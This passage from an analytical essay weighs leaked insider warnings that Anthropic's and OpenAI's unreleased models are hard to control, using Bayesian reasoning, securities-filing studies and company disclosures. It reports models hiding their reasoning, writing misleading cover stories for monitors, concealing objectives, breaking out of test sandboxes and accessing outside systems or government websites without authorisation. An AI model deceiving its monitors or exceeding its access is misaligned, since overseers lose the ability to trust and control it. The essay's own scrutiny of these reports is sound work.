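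The article directly quotes one researcher, who predicted that if companies keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a reasonable worry about future models, but it doesn't describe a test of an existing one. The audience also matters. Boisjoly wrote his memo to a vice-president who could act on it, whereas the article's sources were talking to a reporter, presumably because they wanted the public or the government to respond.

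### What three chosen warnings prove

Selection is the hardest step to judge by intuition, and a short calculation helps. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a simple form when the belief is expressed as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. A ratio near 1 means the evidence does little to favor either explanation.

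Suppose that Larkspur's maker has 2,000 employees and that a reader thinks it equally likely to be careless or careful, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that 10% of staff at a careless firm write a warning before a launch, compared with 5% at a careful one. The company's files then contain warnings from about 200 people if it is careless and about 100 if it is careful.

A leaker who wants to expose the company sends a reporter three warnings. Anyone searching through a hundred warnings can find three, so this evidence was practically certain to be available at either kind of firm. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Thirty warnings would also leave the ratio at 1. In a firm of only 100 people, the ratio rises to about 1.13, because a careful firm that small has a 12% chance of having fewer than three warners.

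Now suppose that an auditor picks 20 employees at random and finds that five of them wrote warnings.

| | Careless firm | Careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that five particular people all wrote warnings | 0.10⁵ = 0.00001 | 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003125 |
| Chance that the other fifteen did not | 0.90¹⁵ = 0.206 | 0.95¹⁵ = 0.463 |
| Ways to choose five people from 20 | 15,504 | 15,504 |
| **Chance of exactly five warners (the product)** | **3.19%** | **0.224%** |

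Dividing 3.19% by 0.224% gives a likelihood ratio of about 14. Even odds therefore become 14 to 1 in favour of the careless firm, a probability of about 93%. A quicker way to get the ratio is to count a factor of 2 for each warner, because 10% is twice 5%, and a factor of 0.90/0.95 for each of the others, which gives 32 × 0.444, or 14.2. A reader who had started at 4 to 1 in favour of the careful firm would end at about 78% for the careless one.

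The auditor was lucky to get such a clear result. A sample of 20 from a careless firm would contain two warners on average, and finding two would favour the conclusion that the firm is careless by only 1.5 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that careless firms produce more warnings, which may be wrong. Careful managers may encourage staff to write down their doubts, while careless ones may discourage it, as companies in the BAT group did. If we swap the two rates, finding the same five warners favours the careful firm by 14 to 1.

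Records that a leaker selected can still be strong evidence because of what they contain. Suppose that 60% of careless companies, but only 5% of careful ones, have an email in which the head of product tells testers to stop checking doses. Finding one such email multiplies the odds that the company is careless by 12, even if the leaker searched for months. So it is useful to ask how often a careful company would have a record just as bad as the leaked one.

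The two dozen sources in the Axios article are more like the leaker's three warnings than the auditor's sample. If 2% of a company's 4,000 employees were frightened, a reporter looking for them would have 80 to choose from. The article doesn't explain how the sources came forward, so readers can't tell from the number of sources whether "many employees" means 2% or half. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would be far more informative than another two dozen interviews.

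In Mills's favour, the article reports that some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. A reporter who had spoken only to the most frightened people would probably have missed this disagreement. The sources' motives may have been mixed. Someone who wants a slowdown has reason to stress the danger, but calling the unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones also flatters the companies that built them.

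These sources also had to be willing to talk, just as a tobacco memo had to pass several stages of selection before anyone could quote it. Employees who feared for their jobs or had no worries to report are less likely to be among them.

### The whole text, the replies and the date

Readers have two sentences from one researcher and the reporter's summary of what everyone else said. They can't see the questions, which could have been open, such as "How is work?", or leading, such as "Are these models too dangerous to release?" The headline also goes further than the article by calling the models "too powerful to ever release". The insiders who believed the problem was fixable presumably thought the models could be released eventually.

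An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

These replies were made to a reporter, whereas step 4 covers the answers managers gave their own staff, such as the OpenAI executives' reported reply about the testing schedule. No comparable answers are public here. Anthropic's reply undermines one proposed solution, keeping the strongest models inside the companies. It also makes the fear more urgent, because employees may already be using the models they think nobody should release.

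The date limits how much foresight we can credit to the sources. By 24 November, everyone in the industry knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An employee who was frightened in late November was partly reacting to public events, so the same fear in an email from April would be much stronger evidence of foresight.

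Some of the evidence about the models' abilities was public as well. Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. This supports the claim that unreleased models are unusually capable, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can control them.

Unlike in most of the older cases, nobody yet knows the outcome, so a reader who writes down an assessment of the article now has some protection against hindsight bias. The article will look prescient if one of these models causes a disaster next year and alarmist if none does. The assessment should record that the sources didn't name the models, because a plaintiff suing over a model released in 2027 would have to show that it was one of those the sources feared.

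### Securities filings as a check

Public statements are most useful for comparison when a company had to make them carefully. American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their material risks in filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company can be held liable for a misleading description. Two studies show what these filings usually contain, and therefore how much a reader can infer from the presence or absence of a warning.

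For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. The average filing had about eleven sentences on legal risks, eight on competition and five on risks to society. Much of the wording was general or hypothetical, though the researchers had no systematic way of measuring this. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities.

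The other study compared filings with harm that had occurred. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used an AI model to sort both into 24 types of risk, and checked samples of its work against a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, they found a filing by the company from before the incident and another from after.

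| Did the company disclose that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The result depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the search case. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies tend to disclose a harm once it could cost them money.

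The omission of a risk from a company's filing is therefore weak evidence of concealment. Half the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed, and the researchers warn that such an omission doesn't establish a breach of duty. But these omissions fell from 68% of incidents in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so an omission is now slightly stronger evidence of concealment than it used to be.

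A general warning is also weak evidence that managers knew about a particular danger. The study counted a match whenever a filing mentioned the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches in a checked sample relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to name the technology, product or harm involved, and companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases.

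The strongest evidence comes from a company that describes a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that this can mislead investors, and they cite cases such as the $100 million that Facebook paid in 2019 over its warnings about the misuse of user data. To find such a case at an AI company, a reader needs a dated internal record of the event and a later filing that warns the event "could" occur.

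### What Anthropic and OpenAI had already said

On 26 October, four weeks before the Axios article, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. Anthropic warned investors about dangerous capabilities, which none of the 50 companies in the 2025 sample had done.

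Several of the warnings closely match what the Axios sources said. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its acknowledgment that people "within our organization" shared this concern. Anthropic also reported that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they were behaving as intended "may decline". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's admission that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

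It would therefore be hard to accuse Anthropic of hiding the general danger, but the filing may still have been incomplete. Its warnings covered what could happen, while the Axios sources said that the most advanced internal models had already proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. If Anthropic's executives had seen such a result for one of its models before 26 October, some of the filing's cautious wording would look misleading. The Axios article gives neither the date of the tests nor the company that ran them.

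Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and that it had found no evidence that they had tried to evade oversight. The Axios sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These accounts probably don't contradict each other, since Anthropic was describing four models in particular incidents and the sources may have been talking about other models, possibly OpenAI's.

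Companies also have a legal incentive to list every danger in a filing, because a warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue later. A long list therefore doesn't prove that executives believed each item, and it can still understate the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, argues that Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models mostly as an ordinary technical problem. The filing is good evidence of what Anthropic told investors, but a poor measure of how frightened its staff were.

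The 2026 study left out OpenAI because it was still a private company, although the databases linked it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Readers have to use OpenAI's voluntary statements instead, which it can word more freely. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

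OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days before the Axios article, described layers of protection that run from training to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

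This is the most promising place to look for a contradiction. OpenAI conceded that isolation alone had failed but presented the combined protections as an answer. If the Axios sources meant that models had also defeated the combined protections, the 18 November statement left out something important. If they meant only that models could escape a sandbox, they were repeating what OpenAI had already admitted. It's unclear from the article which protections the models defeated.

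### Contrary records and what remains

The sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and the best evidence against this is OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. In that case, staff warnings reached people with authority and changed what the company did.

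However, OpenAI announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Executives who delay under such pressure may act differently once it fades. Anthropic's record is also mixed. It delayed some training, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not adopt most of its own proposals for slowing AI development unless the rest of the industry did too.

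An outsider also has to consider unreleased records that might contradict the leak, such as test results showing that monitors catch models when they deceive. As with xAI's disappearing messages, the absence of such records proves little unless someone can show why they are missing.

The Axios article strongly supports the second level of knowledge, that some people at these companies believed in the risk. It more weakly supports the third, that someone told a person with authority. The debates over whether to release models probably involved executives, but the article names none who heard the employees' fears. Leaders had publicly accepted the general danger. Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, had posted in September that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". That remark was about the whole field's pace, so it can't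 show what Amodei had heard about a particular model.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for the fourth level, that people weighed the risk in a decision, but only for that model. There is no known decision about the unnamed models in the article. Employees' opinions, like Meta's research slides, still have to be connected to a decision, whereas an approved rule is itself a decision. There is almost no evidence for the fifth level, that the company said otherwise in public, because both companies had themselves acknowledged much of the danger.

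A fair summary would be that, by November 2026, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies could not safely release certain unreleased models. The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI know they cannot control their models goes well beyond the evidence.

### The record that would change the verdict

Naming the missing record is useful because a reader who can't imagine any document that would change their mind has stopped weighing evidence. For OpenAI, that record would be a test report on a named model, sent to an executive before 18 November, showing that the model had defeated the combined protections. The executive's reply would matter nearly as much. For Anthropic, the equivalent report would have to predate 26 October, or a later version of the prospectus if the company changed the wording.

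Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, provide a good guide to what else to ask for. They list information that developers should release about models doing sensitive work inside the company, such as writing code for the next model. Four of their questions bear directly on the Axios claims:

- Has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors?
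- How does the model score on tests of whether it realises that someone is evaluating it?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- What does the company plan to do when a model behaves in a worrying way?

Some of this information may already be in a government file. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally and to submit quarterly summaries, though the law doesn't specify exactly what they must contain. If a company had told the state that its internal risks were under control while its own tests showed the opposite, that would change the verdict.

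Outsiders can sometimes run the tests themselves. David Rein of the AI testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. His findings make the employees' worries more plausible, although such an exercise is meant to find weaknesses and a careful company would invite it.

Evidence could also reduce concern. If a random survey found that only a handful of staff shared these fears, or if independent testers repeatedly failed to get a model past its monitors, the Axios article would look like an accurate account of a small minority's views.

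### Does strict reading reward secrecy?

A company's critics could object that the procedure favours the company, because it requires full texts, replies and dates, which the company holds and can refuse to release. The company that hides the most would then be the hardest to find at fault, and a whistleblower who risked a career to copy three pages would be told they were not enough.

The objection fails because people can act on a leak without first proving what the company knew. They can do this because three different conclusions need different amounts of evidence.

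Opening an investigation requires the least evidence. A specific report of serious danger from someone in a position to know should be enough, even if it is more likely wrong than right, because a mistaken inquiry mostly wastes time and legal fees. An investigator can also compel the company to produce the missing records, as Alabama's Attorney General has tried to do with OpenAI, so the company gains much less by hiding them. The Axios article easily meets this threshold because it has many sources and Anthropic's prospectus supports parts of what they said.

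How much evidence a precaution requires depends on its cost and the harm it could prevent. Suppose delaying Larkspur for a week would cost $1 million and would prevent dosing errors that could cause $50 million of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of those errors is above 2%, whether or not any manager knew about them. By the same reasoning, the Axios article is enough evidence to justify independent testing of the strongest unreleased models before their makers release them or use them more widely inside the company. Ending all training, as some insiders wanted, would cost far more, so it requires better evidence than anonymous interviews.

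Concluding that a company knew about a risk is an accusation against people, so it deserves the full procedure. A mistake can make an honest manager look like a liar, and it can also protect a guilty one, because a company that disproves one exaggerated charge will use that to dismiss the accurate ones. The article doesn't reach this conclusion about either company, except for the general dangers that both had already described in public.

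Secrecy still has some advantage, because a company whose managers never write anything down may escape the charge that it knew, even after an investigation. The odds rarely justify removing this advantage by treating a refusal to release records as a confession. If 90% of careless companies and 60% of careful ones would refuse, a refusal favours carelessness by only 1.5 to 1. That is a good reason to send a subpoena or to require a test before release, but it can't show what any manager had read.
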